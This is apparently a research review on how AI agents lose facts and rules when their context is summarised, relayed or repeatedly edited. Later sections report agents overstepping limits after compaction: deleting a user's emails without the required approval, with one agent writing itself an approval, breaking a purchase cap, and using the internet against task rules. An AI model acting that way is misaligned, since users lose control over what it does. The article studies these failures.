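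How much an omission hurt performance also depended on whether the information existed anywhere else. In web-search tasks, the agent's findings existed mainly in its context. Average success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% over the same range, even though the histories grew longer too. The agent's edits were already saved in the files, where it could read them again. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found that agents whose summaries omitted something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work.

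### A sum with one number missing

A single omission can spoil an answer, even when the source contains only a few numbers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LightThinker++* from LightThinker, their method for compressing a model's reasoning as it works. After each paragraph, the model stores its content in seven or nine vectors, much like the soft tokens of He and colleagues, and continues without the original text.

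In the problem, a chocolate factory makes 50,000 bars in a month, with 8,000 in the first week, half as many in the second and three times as many as in the first week in the third. The model had to find the fourth week's output. It correctly calculated 8,000 + 4,000 + 24,000 = 36,000 for the first three weeks, leaving 14,000 for the fourth, and then checked the result. When it wrote out the solution, it listed the three weekly figures correctly. After another compression, it added them up as 4,000 + 4,000 + 24,000 = 32,000 and answered 18,000.

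Zhu and colleagues infer that the compression had kept 4,000 and 24,000 but lost 8,000. The model used the second week's figure twice rather than leaving a gap. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, so checking the additions and subtractions would not have revealed the error. The missing number was still available, because LightThinker never compresses the question, which gives the first week's production as 8,000 bars.

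They describe such failures as common on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems that the example comes from. Overall accuracy still fell only slightly, from 90.9% to 90.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 91.4% to 88.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

LightThinker++, the later version, replaces the vectors with written summaries and lets the model reopen the full text of an earlier step. In one problem, the model reopened a step to recover the number of Lego sets somebody owned, which the summary had not reliably preserved. Across four sets of problems, the Qwen model averaged 60.0% when it could reopen steps and 53.6% when it had only the summaries. A version trained without any compression averaged 59.6%.

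## Passing twelve facts through six agents with an instruction to keep them verbatim

The easiest way to protect exact values in a summary is to tell the model in the prompt to copy them. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, includes a compaction prompt with the line "copy figures, quotes and names exactly as the transcript gives them". A plugin for LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a similar line about file paths, identifiers, numbers and web addresses.

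Many compaction prompts don't include an instruction to keep facts verbatim. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction*, as of May 2026, requests "anything that would be helpful" and doesn't mention exact values. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the whole default, so a developer who wrote only "keep all numbers verbatim" would lose the request for the state of the work and the next steps. Coder, which makes the coding agent Mux, lists file paths and function names among the things its summaries should include, but gives "Preserve exact file paths and command output" only as an example of a line users might add.

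Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested what a verbatim instruction achieves when the model has no need to leave anything out.

### Six hops, five formats and two scores

The test used short briefs like those an employee might write when handing a job to a colleague. A program generated each brief from twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a logistics job. A software brief might include the names of a ticket's owner and reviewer, a deadline in days, a budget, two port numbers and a rule against rolling back the database schema.

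One agent rewrote the brief. The next agent saw only that message and rewrote it in turn, and so on for six hops, a hop being one step in which a model reads the previous message and writes the next. Every agent had instructions to pass on the complete brief, and each chain kept to one of five formats:

- free prose;
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim;
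- JSON, a common format for structured data, with the same six headings each time (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions);
- triples, which are lines such as "ticket | owner | Felix Okafor";
- key-value lines such as "ticket_owner: Felix Okafor", with no fixed list of keys.

The two prose formats differ only in the instruction, so the gap between them measures its effect. But the instruction was both to include every fact and to copy it exactly, and the test can't separate the effects of these two requirements.

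Zeng measured recall, the share of facts that survived, in two ways. For the question score, a model read only the latest message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. For the string score, a program searched the message for each fact's original wording.

The two scores catch different errors. If an agent changes "14 days" to "two weeks", the string score counts a loss, while the question score may not. If an agent swaps the owner and the reviewer, the string score can count both names as kept because they are still in the message, but the question score counts both as wrong. This swap is a misattachment, as is the wrong water-damage limit in the burst-pipe summary.

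### A strong model barely needed the instruction

In June 2026 Zeng ran 100 briefs through DeepSeek-V4-Flash in each format. After six hops, the question score was at least 97.3% in every format. With the verbatim instruction it was 100%, so all 1,200 facts survived. If losses are independent, the chance of losing a fact over six hops is below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence.

Free prose did almost as well, so the instruction could improve very little. Zeng gives final scores for all five formats on a set of 50 briefs, where free prose scored 99.8%, losing one fact out of 600.

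The string score shows a clearer benefit. Zeng repeated most of the test with a second strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, using only the string score. After six hops, 95.1% of the facts kept their original wording in free prose, compared with 99.5% under the instruction, so the instruction prevented about nine tenths of the changes in wording. The scores don't record what changed, which matters because "two weeks" is a fair substitute for "14 days" but a reworded file path is useless.

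Messages in instructed prose were also shorter, averaging 143 tokens against 194 for JSON, which scored 99.8%. DeepSeek generated 139 hidden reasoning tokens per hop with instructed prose and 574 with JSON, so the total billed output was about 63% lower with instructed prose. Key-value messages were the shortest, at 135 tokens, but they lost about one fact in every three briefs.

Real agents usually do more than pass messages on. In another test, each agent first had to explain which item in the brief was most urgent, and a program removed the explanation before forwarding the rest. Output grew by 24% to 53%, but no format's question score changed by more than 0.4 points.

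These results probably hold for the best current models too, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of the relay model, was the weakest of six models in a November experiment by Liu (*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). Other studies have found that information decays quickly along a chain of models, for instance when each one translates the text. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, because the models in those studies had to transform the content, while the relay agents only had to restate it.

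### Loss on first encoding, and drift afterwards

The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2024. Zeng ran a reduced-precision version of it on a home graphics card, and it relayed 50 briefs in each format. With the verbatim instruction, its question score fell from 96.2% after the first hop to 81.7% after the sixth, or from about eleven and a half facts per brief to just under ten. With JSON, the score started at 80.0% but then fell only 4.7 points.

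Zeng separates the information lost when the first agent converts the brief into the required format (encoding loss) from the information lost afterwards, as agents rewrite the formatted message (drift).

Instructed prose lost 3.8% of its facts at the first hop and about 3.2% of those remaining at each later hop. The brief was already in prose, so the first hop was much like the others. JSON lost 20% at the first hop and about 1.2% of the remaining facts at each later hop. The first agent had to sort twelve facts under six headings, which was hard for such a small model. Later agents received a completed form and only had to fill in the same form again.

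If those rates continued, JSON would overtake instructed prose at about the tenth hop. Zeng gives a similar estimate and points out that it goes beyond the data. Judging by the *TraceLab* logs, few agents would reach a tenth hop by compaction alone.

The string scores are available for every format and for both models:

| Format | MiMo, hop 1 | MiMo, hop 6 | Qwen, hop 1 | Qwen, hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
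| Prose with verbatim instruction | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 96.4% | 95.1% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON | 99.9% | 100% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Triples | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key-value lines | 90.6% | 90.7% | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The weak model still lost facts when told to keep them verbatim, but it lost them more slowly than when it wrote free prose. It scored 7.4 points higher with the instruction after one hop and 10.8 points higher after six.

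JSON ends almost level with instructed prose in this table, but its question score is about six points lower. Zeng suggests that the weak model's messages sometimes kept a value but garbled what it referred to. The gap in question scores is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −1 to 13 points.

Structure alone did not prevent drift. Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON on first encoding, then lost another 14.2 points on the question score. Triples lost 20.7 points after the first hop, nearly as many as free prose, which lost 21.8. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give every fact a permanent place, which key-value lines lack. That is plausible, but JSON was the only format with fixed headings, so its advantage may have another cause, such as the model having seen far more JSON than triples in training.

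Only 1% of the weak model's messages were invalid JSON, but other models have failed at that step. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared models that requested tools in a structured format with models that requested them in plain language. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL scored zero with the structured format, mostly because they could not produce valid JSON, but 39.4% and 33.8% with plain language. GPT-5's scores with the two methods were within 1.6 points of each other. Claude Sonnet was an exception, scoring only 18.8% with the structured format, possibly because of how the test connected to it.

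The format of the text a model reads can matter as much as the format it writes. In *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026), a small model had to repeat a fixed answer nine times. It made no errors when the answer followed a marker on a line of its own, but never repeated it correctly when it was inside a JSON field or quotation marks. In a longer, repetitive answer, it changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. Nine repetitions with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule about JSON, but they justify testing a prompt's layout before relying on it.

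Prose also suits separate facts, like the twelve here, better than nested calculations. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether models could recover expressions such as (A + B) × C from a word problem or from a structured notation. With eight operators, the strongest Qwen3 models recovered 78% to 82% of the expressions from the notation, while their accuracy on word problems fell sharply as the expressions grew. An ordinary program wrote the notation, so the results exclude any errors a model might make in writing it. The payment rule in the burst-pipe claim is a small nested expression, so a list of its amounts would not preserve it.

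Zeng recommends choosing a format to suit the weakest model in a chain. The recommended format is prose with a verbatim instruction for short chains or strong models, and JSON for long chains of weak models. Zeng suggests that a strong model should ideally do the first conversion to JSON, but did not test that combination.

### A planted name

Agents told to copy a message faithfully also preserve its errors. To measure this, Zeng ran 40 briefs through the weak model in each format and had a program change one name after the third hop. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. Three more agents then relayed the altered message, while another three relayed the unaltered message for comparison. The program could make the swap in 164 of the 200 chains, because the name had already disappeared from the other 36.

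The wrong name remained after the sixth hop in 83% of the key-value chains, 97% of the JSON chains and all 37 chains with the verbatim instruction. In the unaltered chains, the correct name survived at similar rates, from 86% to 100%. Nothing else in the brief indicated who owned the ticket, so no agent could have detected the error.

The test did not detect the error spreading to other facts, but the samples were too small to rule out damage of up to 13 points to those facts in free prose. The survival rates may also be somewhat too high, because they cover only names that the weak model had already copied three times. Zeng did not plant errors in the strong model's messages, but a model that kept all 1,200 facts would presumably keep a wrong name too.

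An agent could catch an error that conflicts with something else in its context, but two studies suggest that it often won't. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that agents moved towards another agent's wrong answer even when they had enough evidence to correct it. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory, and 80% of the altered values were still there at the end of the dialogue. When asked to diagnose the resulting failures without being told its answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two thirds of the cases involving altered values.

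Models correct some errors as they copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that models transcribing images of text often restored short scrambled words to their familiar spelling, but left words of eight or more letters scrambled. A model might therefore correct a misspelt "policy", but it couldn't correct a claim number this way because claim numbers have no familiar spelling.

Suppose the first summary of the burst-pipe claim wrongly gives $500,000 as the limit for water damage. If the verbatim instruction then works perfectly, every later summary will repeat the error. A program that compared each summary with the one before it would find no discrepancy, because finding the error requires comparing a summary with the original policy.

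Compaction prompts can make this harder to catch. One version in Jiang and colleagues presents the summary as the agent's own verified work, with the instruction "do not re-derive or second-guess them" about the figures and decisions in it. That saves the agent from repeating work, but it would also discourage an agent from reopening the policy to check the limit.

### No length limit and nothing to select

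Zeng's briefs were unusually easy to preserve. Each contained little besides its twelve facts, and the agents had no length limit and did not have to decide what to keep. No new material arrived between hops either, whereas an agent that compacts several times has to combine its old summary with everything it has read since. The prompts in Jiang and colleagues set a limit of about 682 words and warn against copying the transcript wholesale, so the model has to choose which figures to copy exactly. The relay did not test whether preservation instructions still work under that pressure.

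Liu's November experiment shows how much harder a chain becomes when agents must decide what to put in the message. It used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space for all the rules of any of the games. Liu had written such a note for each one, and even the weakest model almost always won with it.

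All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had reached about the level the single agent reached after four games. Liu then let the writer of each note read the records of all the earlier games instead of only the previous note and the latest game. The next agent still received just 300 characters. This change recovered 70% to 82% of the shortfall in the games where it had been greatest. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the share of a game's rules included in the notes rose from 24% to 47%.

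Liu told writers to include their evidence, to revise the note they had received, or to keep a running list of confirmed, rejected and unresolved ideas, but these instructions hardly helped. None of them required verbatim copying, and the agents had to work out the rules for themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Zeng's. An instruction to copy works on facts already in the text, but it doesn't help the writer recognise that a detail from the first game will explain something in the fifth.

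The same can happen with an exact value. An agent may read a policy's renewal date early on, when it seems irrelevant, and leave it out of the first summary. If a later question depends on that date, a second summary based on the first cannot restore it, however carefully the model copies. Liu recommends writing each new summary from the full record, which gives the model another chance to include the date once it is clearly relevant.

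## Editing the same document for twenty rounds

Zeng's relay lost almost nothing over six hops, probably because each agent only had to restate a short brief. Models lose far more when they have to change the text at every step. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark in which a model makes 20 successive edits to a document. The three best of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged an average of 25% of the content.

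### Edits that should cancel out

The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and textile patterns. Each of its 310 test cases starts with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need.

The 20 edits form ten pairs, and the second edit in each pair reverses the first. For example, the first instruction might be to split a ledger into a file for each expense category, and the second to merge the files back into one ledger. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, its instruction includes saving that information in a separate file. A perfect model would therefore reproduce the original document after every pair, so researchers can check for errors without writing out the correct result of each edit.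 Each edit runs in a new session, where the model has the current files and the instruction but not the original document, much like an agent that has only its latest summary.

For each kind of document, the team wrote a program that breaks the text into parts, such as ledger entries or ingredients, and scores how well they match the original. Differences in spacing or quotation marks don't lower the score. The score doesn't show which edit in a pair went wrong. A model could also score well by skipping the first edit, which would leave it nothing to reverse, but this seems to have been rare. GPT-5.4 reviewed about 12,400 edits and judged that the models had at least partly carried out the instruction in 93.8% of them.

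### What made the damage worse

GPT-5.4's average score fell from 94.3% after the first pair of edits to 71.5% after the tenth pair. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, but less than 1% for Python programs.

The team also varied the conditions for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
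|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No unneeded files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools for running code and handling files | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| The same pair of edits repeated ten times | 94.0% | 87.1% |

The last three rows come from smaller sets of documents, so they are not exactly comparable with the first, but the effect of length is still clear. The longest documents scored 7 points below the shortest after two edits and 31 points below after 20.

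The result with tools is surprising because a short program can sort a ledger without changing any amounts. But GPT-5.4 wrote files out itself in roughly half of its runs, so it could miscopy something just as before. Microsoft cautions that the tools were simple and don't represent products built for a particular job.

In tests of single pairs with GPT-5.2, documents with many numbers and repetitive documents both held up slightly better than ordinary prose. The result for repetitive documents seems to contradict the copying experiments, where repetition caused errors. The difference is probably that a repetitive document such as a ledger has varying dates and amounts, which keep its entries distinct.

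### A ledger with the right total

An invented ledger shows how an edit of this kind can go wrong without losing a figure:

| Date | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Printing | $412.50 |
| 9 March | Travel | $186.20 |
| 17 March | Printing | $275.00 |
| 24 March | Rent | $1,900.00 |

Suppose a model splits the ledger by category and puts the 17 March printing bill in the travel file. The next edit merges the files and labels each entry by the file it came from. The new ledger still has four entries, every amount is correct, and the total is still $2,773.70. But printing now comes to $412.50 instead of $687.50, and travel to $461.20 instead of $186.20. If the next instruction is to convert travel costs to euros, the model will convert the printing bill as well, and the misattachment will have changed the amount.

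The benchmark would count the wrong category as changed content, because no entry is missing. To separate deleted content from changed content, the team compared the number of parts before and after a pair of edits. If 95 of 100 entries remain and the overall score is 80%, deletion accounts for 5 of the 20 lost points and changed content for the other 15. Deletion made up 22% to 27% of the damage for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so about three quarters was content that was present but wrong. For the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, deletion made up 70% to 73%.

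This count can miss a deletion if the model also invents an entry, since the two cancel out. But the team also labelled individual failures by type, and deletions made up 28% of Opus 4.6's, close to the first estimate. Better models therefore leave errors that are harder to notice. A reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but has to check the entries against the original to find a wrong category.

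### A few large failures

Most of the damage happened in sudden drops, though the falling averages make it look gradual. The team called a failure critical if the score fell by at least 10 points over one pair of edits. These failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's losses, although 45% of its runs never had one. The remaining runs lost about 48 points to critical failures on average. Smaller errors lowered the score by only about 6 points per run.

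A failure can be fairly rare at each step and still be likely over a long job. If each pair of edits has a probability p of causing a critical failure, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 8%, that comes to 57% over ten pairs, close to the 55% measured for GPT-5.4. The actual risk started higher, at 13.9% on the first pair, and then fell. If it had stayed at 13.9%, 78% of runs would have failed. The documents that survived the early edits were probably the easier ones, and each document had only five to ten different pairs of edits, so later rounds often repeated a task. Damage still built up when the team extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

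The losses last because each edit starts from the previous output. Even a model that handles the fourth round perfectly will preserve whatever went wrong in the third, just as Zeng's relay agents preserved a planted name. Earlier errors also made about 8% of the instructions in the worst-scoring rounds impossible to follow, for instance because the entries they referred to had disappeared.

### Why each version can look sound

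Someone who reads only the latest version can miss the damage, because the document looks complete and well formatted. Comparing it with the original doesn't always reveal the damage either. The team asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched their originals in meaning. Among documents of about the right length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the specialised programs. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because these usually still resembled the originals.

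*PaperAnchor* (2026) found something similar in research papers with planted errors in their figures. Correcting the errors did not raise the score a fresh reviewer gave the paper. Having a model audit the figures worked much better, and Claude Opus caught nearly all the planted errors. But the corrections also changed some figures that were right, mostly in one paper where the audit counted different models from the original calculation. Correcting a paper after an audit is another round of editing, so it carries some of the same risk.

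Some damage doesn't show in the text. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on office files, found that the agents often made edits that looked reasonable locally but lost track of the whole document or broke its structure, including formulas. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with its current result, the total stays correct until someone changes one of the amounts above it.

### Newer models on single edits

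Scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The models of late 2026 would probably do better still. *WordEval* (2026) gives some idea of the errors they still make, though it tests one edit to a Word document at a time. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 tasks, and in 59 of them it produced a valid document containing an error. In 23 of those 59, the requested item was there but had the wrong setting, such as the numbering format of a footnote. Only five involved a change in the wrong place or an unrequested one.

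That is encouraging for figures elsewhere in the document, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 would do after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 also kept most documents nearly intact through its first pair of edits. Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that working products can reduce the damage by verifying each result. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of what an office would lose in practice, though it is much better evidence that a model's success on one edit doesn't predict how it will do over a long series.

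### A hundred rounds of translation

An older experiment tracked individual facts over more rounds. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. As in DELEGATE-52, a perfect round trip would preserve the meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news story from English into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the second round, the car was worth "up to £50,000". By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 rounds the money went to a small car.

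The digits stayed the same in every version the paper prints, but the currency changed, and the amount was described first as the value of a car, then as a fine, and then as a payment. In the first change, the qualifier "up to" turned an exact value into a maximum, and the sentence still read naturally.

Llama lost facts from news stories about four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that similarity to English and the amount of each language in the training data both play a part in this difference. Using two models in the same chain did not help with French. Drift slowed but did not stop when the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or used stricter prompts that discouraged departures from the text.

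These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far weaker than those in DELEGATE-52, so the measured speed of the drift is out of date. Stricter prompts helped them, as they did the weak model in Zeng's relay.

### Memories that become worse than none

Some agents keep a memory file of lessons for future work and rewrite it after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what repeated updates do to such a file in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test based on coloured grids, that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model was then given the correct solutions and went through the puzzles one at a time, updating its memory file after each. By the tenth pass, it could solve only 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used that file.

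When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its memory from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 refreshes. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage must have come from the piecemeal updates. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that an early mistake becomes part of the material for the next rewrite. They also found that the models grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. This is much like dropping the words "for water damage" from a policy limit, though the experiments measured whether the models solved tasks, not whether exact values survived.

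Newer models declined too, even with full control over what to keep, revise or delete. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of puzzles without memory and 80% with it, but fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, still above its 40% without memory, so rewriting doesn't always leave an agent worse off than having no memory.

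Keeping the raw records was a strong alternative to summarising them. On AppWorld's simulated apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory and 73% with the full logs of earlier attempts in its context. Three methods that turned the logs into lessons scored between 65% and 68%. One of them reached 76% when it had correct solutions to learn from, so summarising can still beat raw logs when the material is good enough. Raw logs keep growing, and an agent will eventually have to shorten them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and summarising them only when there is a reason to, instead of after every task. Their one-pass result also supports Liu's advice to write each new summary from the full record.

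## Limits and prohibitions an agent must still obey after compaction

A summary of an agent's context can lose rules as well as facts, whether the rule includes an exact value ("Retry at most 7 times, not the default 3") or not ("don't delete anything until I tell you to"). An agent will notice that an account number is missing when it needs the number, but it can carry on working without a prohibition, and nothing prompts it to look for the rule.

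### Twenty project decisions

Zahn and Chana, who ran the test with 2,000 drug measurements, also planted 20 rules in a simulated project conversation of 88 turns. Each rule came up once, in passing, and each went against the usual choice. The retry limit was 7 instead of 3, the response-time target was 73 milliseconds instead of 100, and the client had vetoed Redis, a popular data store. The model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised the conversation. The researchers then added more work and had the model summarise again, for three compactions in all. These are averages over five runs:

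| Compactions | Compression ratio | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two | 17 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Three | 31 | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The results don't separate numeric limits from other rules. The rules lost after three compactions included the retry limit, the Redis veto and a requirement to deploy only in the EU. The results also don't show whether a "partly correct" rule had a vaguer number, a wrong number or a missing condition.

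Repeated rewriting and tighter compression increased together, so it is also unclear how much of the damage each caused. If the ratios are relative to the original 23,000 characters, the three summaries had about 130, 70 and 37 characters per rule. "Retry limit is 7, not 3" takes 23 characters, so the third summary could have held all 20 rules, but they would have filled most of it.

When Sonnet 4.5 lost a drug measurement, it replied that it didn't have the information. Zahn and Chana report that when the model lost project rules, it gave no such warning and went back to the usual choice. A retry limit has a usual value to go back to, unlike a drug measurement. If the summary omits a project's retry limit of 7, the agent will probably write 3 instead, and the code will then contain a wrong limit that looks ordinary to a reviewer.

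### Three rules at the start of a task

A model might treat a rule mentioned in passing as minor, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at rules that were a formal part of the task. Their October study used ProgramBench, where an agent can run an existing program but not read its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The task prompt forbids the agent to copy the original program, submit anything derived from it, or use the internet, and none of these rules contains a number.

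The prompt appears once, at the start, so after compaction the agent knows the rules only if its summary restates them. The instructions were to include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist" in the summary. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each summary still stated each rule, in any wording.

| Model | Average rules missing, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
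|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the judge. Where they differed, the judge was usually too lenient, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Losses accumulate as each summary builds on the last. But the GPT models compacted far more often than Opus, so they probably account for more of the later summaries, which would make the rise look steeper than it is within a single run. For the same reason, the averages in the table somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models, but the gap was already there at the first compaction, when both GPT models dropped more than one rule.

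There was little sign of this in the benchmark scores, which hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when Salle and colleagues made compaction more or less frequent. A score depends on whether the finished program works, and an agent can write a working program without a rule against copying.

There is only weak evidence that the missing rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues took the runs in which the agent had broken no rules before its first compaction, and checked whether it broke each rule between one summary and the next. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. All 26 violations involved the internet. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so a lost rule can't have caused those violations.

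### What users asked for in real coding sessions

The same study examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept each one. The judge found that 81% were kept, and a stricter second judge found 75.5%. Each constraint had to survive only one compaction, which helps explain why the retention rate is so much higher than for the GPT models on ProgramBench.

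The summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but they lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

This study has a separate category for exact values, which covers numbers, settings and file paths, along with some longer items such as checklists. Among the constraints that became relevant again later in the session, the summaries had dropped 5 of 42 exact values (12%), none of 45 product descriptions, and 13 of 51 instructions about working methods and things to leave alone (25%). The samples are small, but they suggest exact values are lost less often than instructions of this kind.

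Nearly all the losses were omissions. The summary contradicted the user in only 3 of the 269 cases and contained nothing useful about the constraint in 48. But the judge accepted anything that kept the substance, so a slightly vaguer number could have counted as preserved.

Agents sometimes violated constraints even when the summary preserved them. They violated 26 of the 137 preserved constraints that came up again (19%), including 8 of 37 exact values. They violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%), but again the difference could be due to chance.

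### Why rules about conduct go first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, such as what to build next. It can continue without knowing that it must ask before committing code, so the summary may leave that rule out.

Some instructions also recur elsewhere in the context more than others. If a user asks for a warning message, the message appears in the agent's plans, code and test results, and a summary of any of these is likely to mention it. If a user tells the agent to leave a file alone and the agent obeys, the original sentence may be the only trace of the instruction.

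In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted rules into long histories and had several models summarise the histories. Repeating a rule made it more likely to survive, and most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions. Rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, survived least often on average.

A rule's position also affected whether it survived. In one set of runs with gpt-oss-120b, a rule survived 36% of the time when it was in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. The pattern did not hold in every setting. Where it does hold, standing rules are more likely to be lost, because people tend to give them at the start.

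### An inbox that the agent was told not to touch

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said that an AI assistant called OpenClaw had begun deleting Yue's emails despite an instruction to confirm first. The deletions reportedly began after a compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

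No agent deleted anything before the compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. These sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times with slightly different wording, so the 30% is a rough estimate. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, and agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from them (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%).

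As a control, the researchers continued from the same summaries but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. Deletions fell to 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the agent wrote itself something resembling an approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The missing rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but gpt-oss-120b sometimes disobeyed the rule even when it was in its context.

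In at least one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. This change was probably more dangerous than leaving the rule out, because it gave the agent an instruction to do what the user had forbidden. The study doesn't report how many summaries did this.

### Asking the summary to keep the rules

Three quarters of the inbox summaries lost the rule, even though they used the prompt from Pi, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a more direct request in a larger experiment. They put one of 15 rules into the first message of histories of about 100,000 tokens, which the models reduced to a few hundred tokens. They extended Anthropic's default prompt with an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly, with its conditions and details.

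| Model | Rules kept with the default prompt | Rules kept with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3% | 37.6% |

The instruction helped a great deal, but the summaries still left out most of the rules. With no length limit, the strong model in Zeng's relay lost nothing under a similar instruction.

These histories were unusually hard because each one joined about 128 ChatGPT conversations on similar topics, so more than a hundred other conversations followed the one that contained the rule. With Pi's prompt, the stronger GPT-5.4-mini kept 6.7% of the rules in chats like these but 98.0% in long research sessions. None of the 15 rules sets a numeric limit, so the test doesn't show whether an instruction to preserve constraints would also preserve a number such as the 7 in a retry limit.

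### Swapping the model that writes the summary

When an agent breaks a rule after compaction, either the summary or the agent reading it could be at fault. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated these two causes. Chen gave seven models a company rule, then some routine work, then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule in 189 runs. When a summary replaced the history, the models broke one in 30% of runs.

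One of the nine rules was a numeric limit, a ban on purchases above $100. After compaction, agents broke it in 9 of 21 runs (43%). They broke the other four company-specific rules at rates from 33%, for a rule about where to deploy software, to 67%, for a rule that emails must be in English. With 21 runs per rule, there is no sign that a numeric limit is more or less likely to be broken than the others. Chen graded runs by the size of the purchase, so the results don't show whether a summary had omitted the $100 limit or changed it. Agents rarely broke the four general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, probably because models learn in training to refuse such requests anyway.

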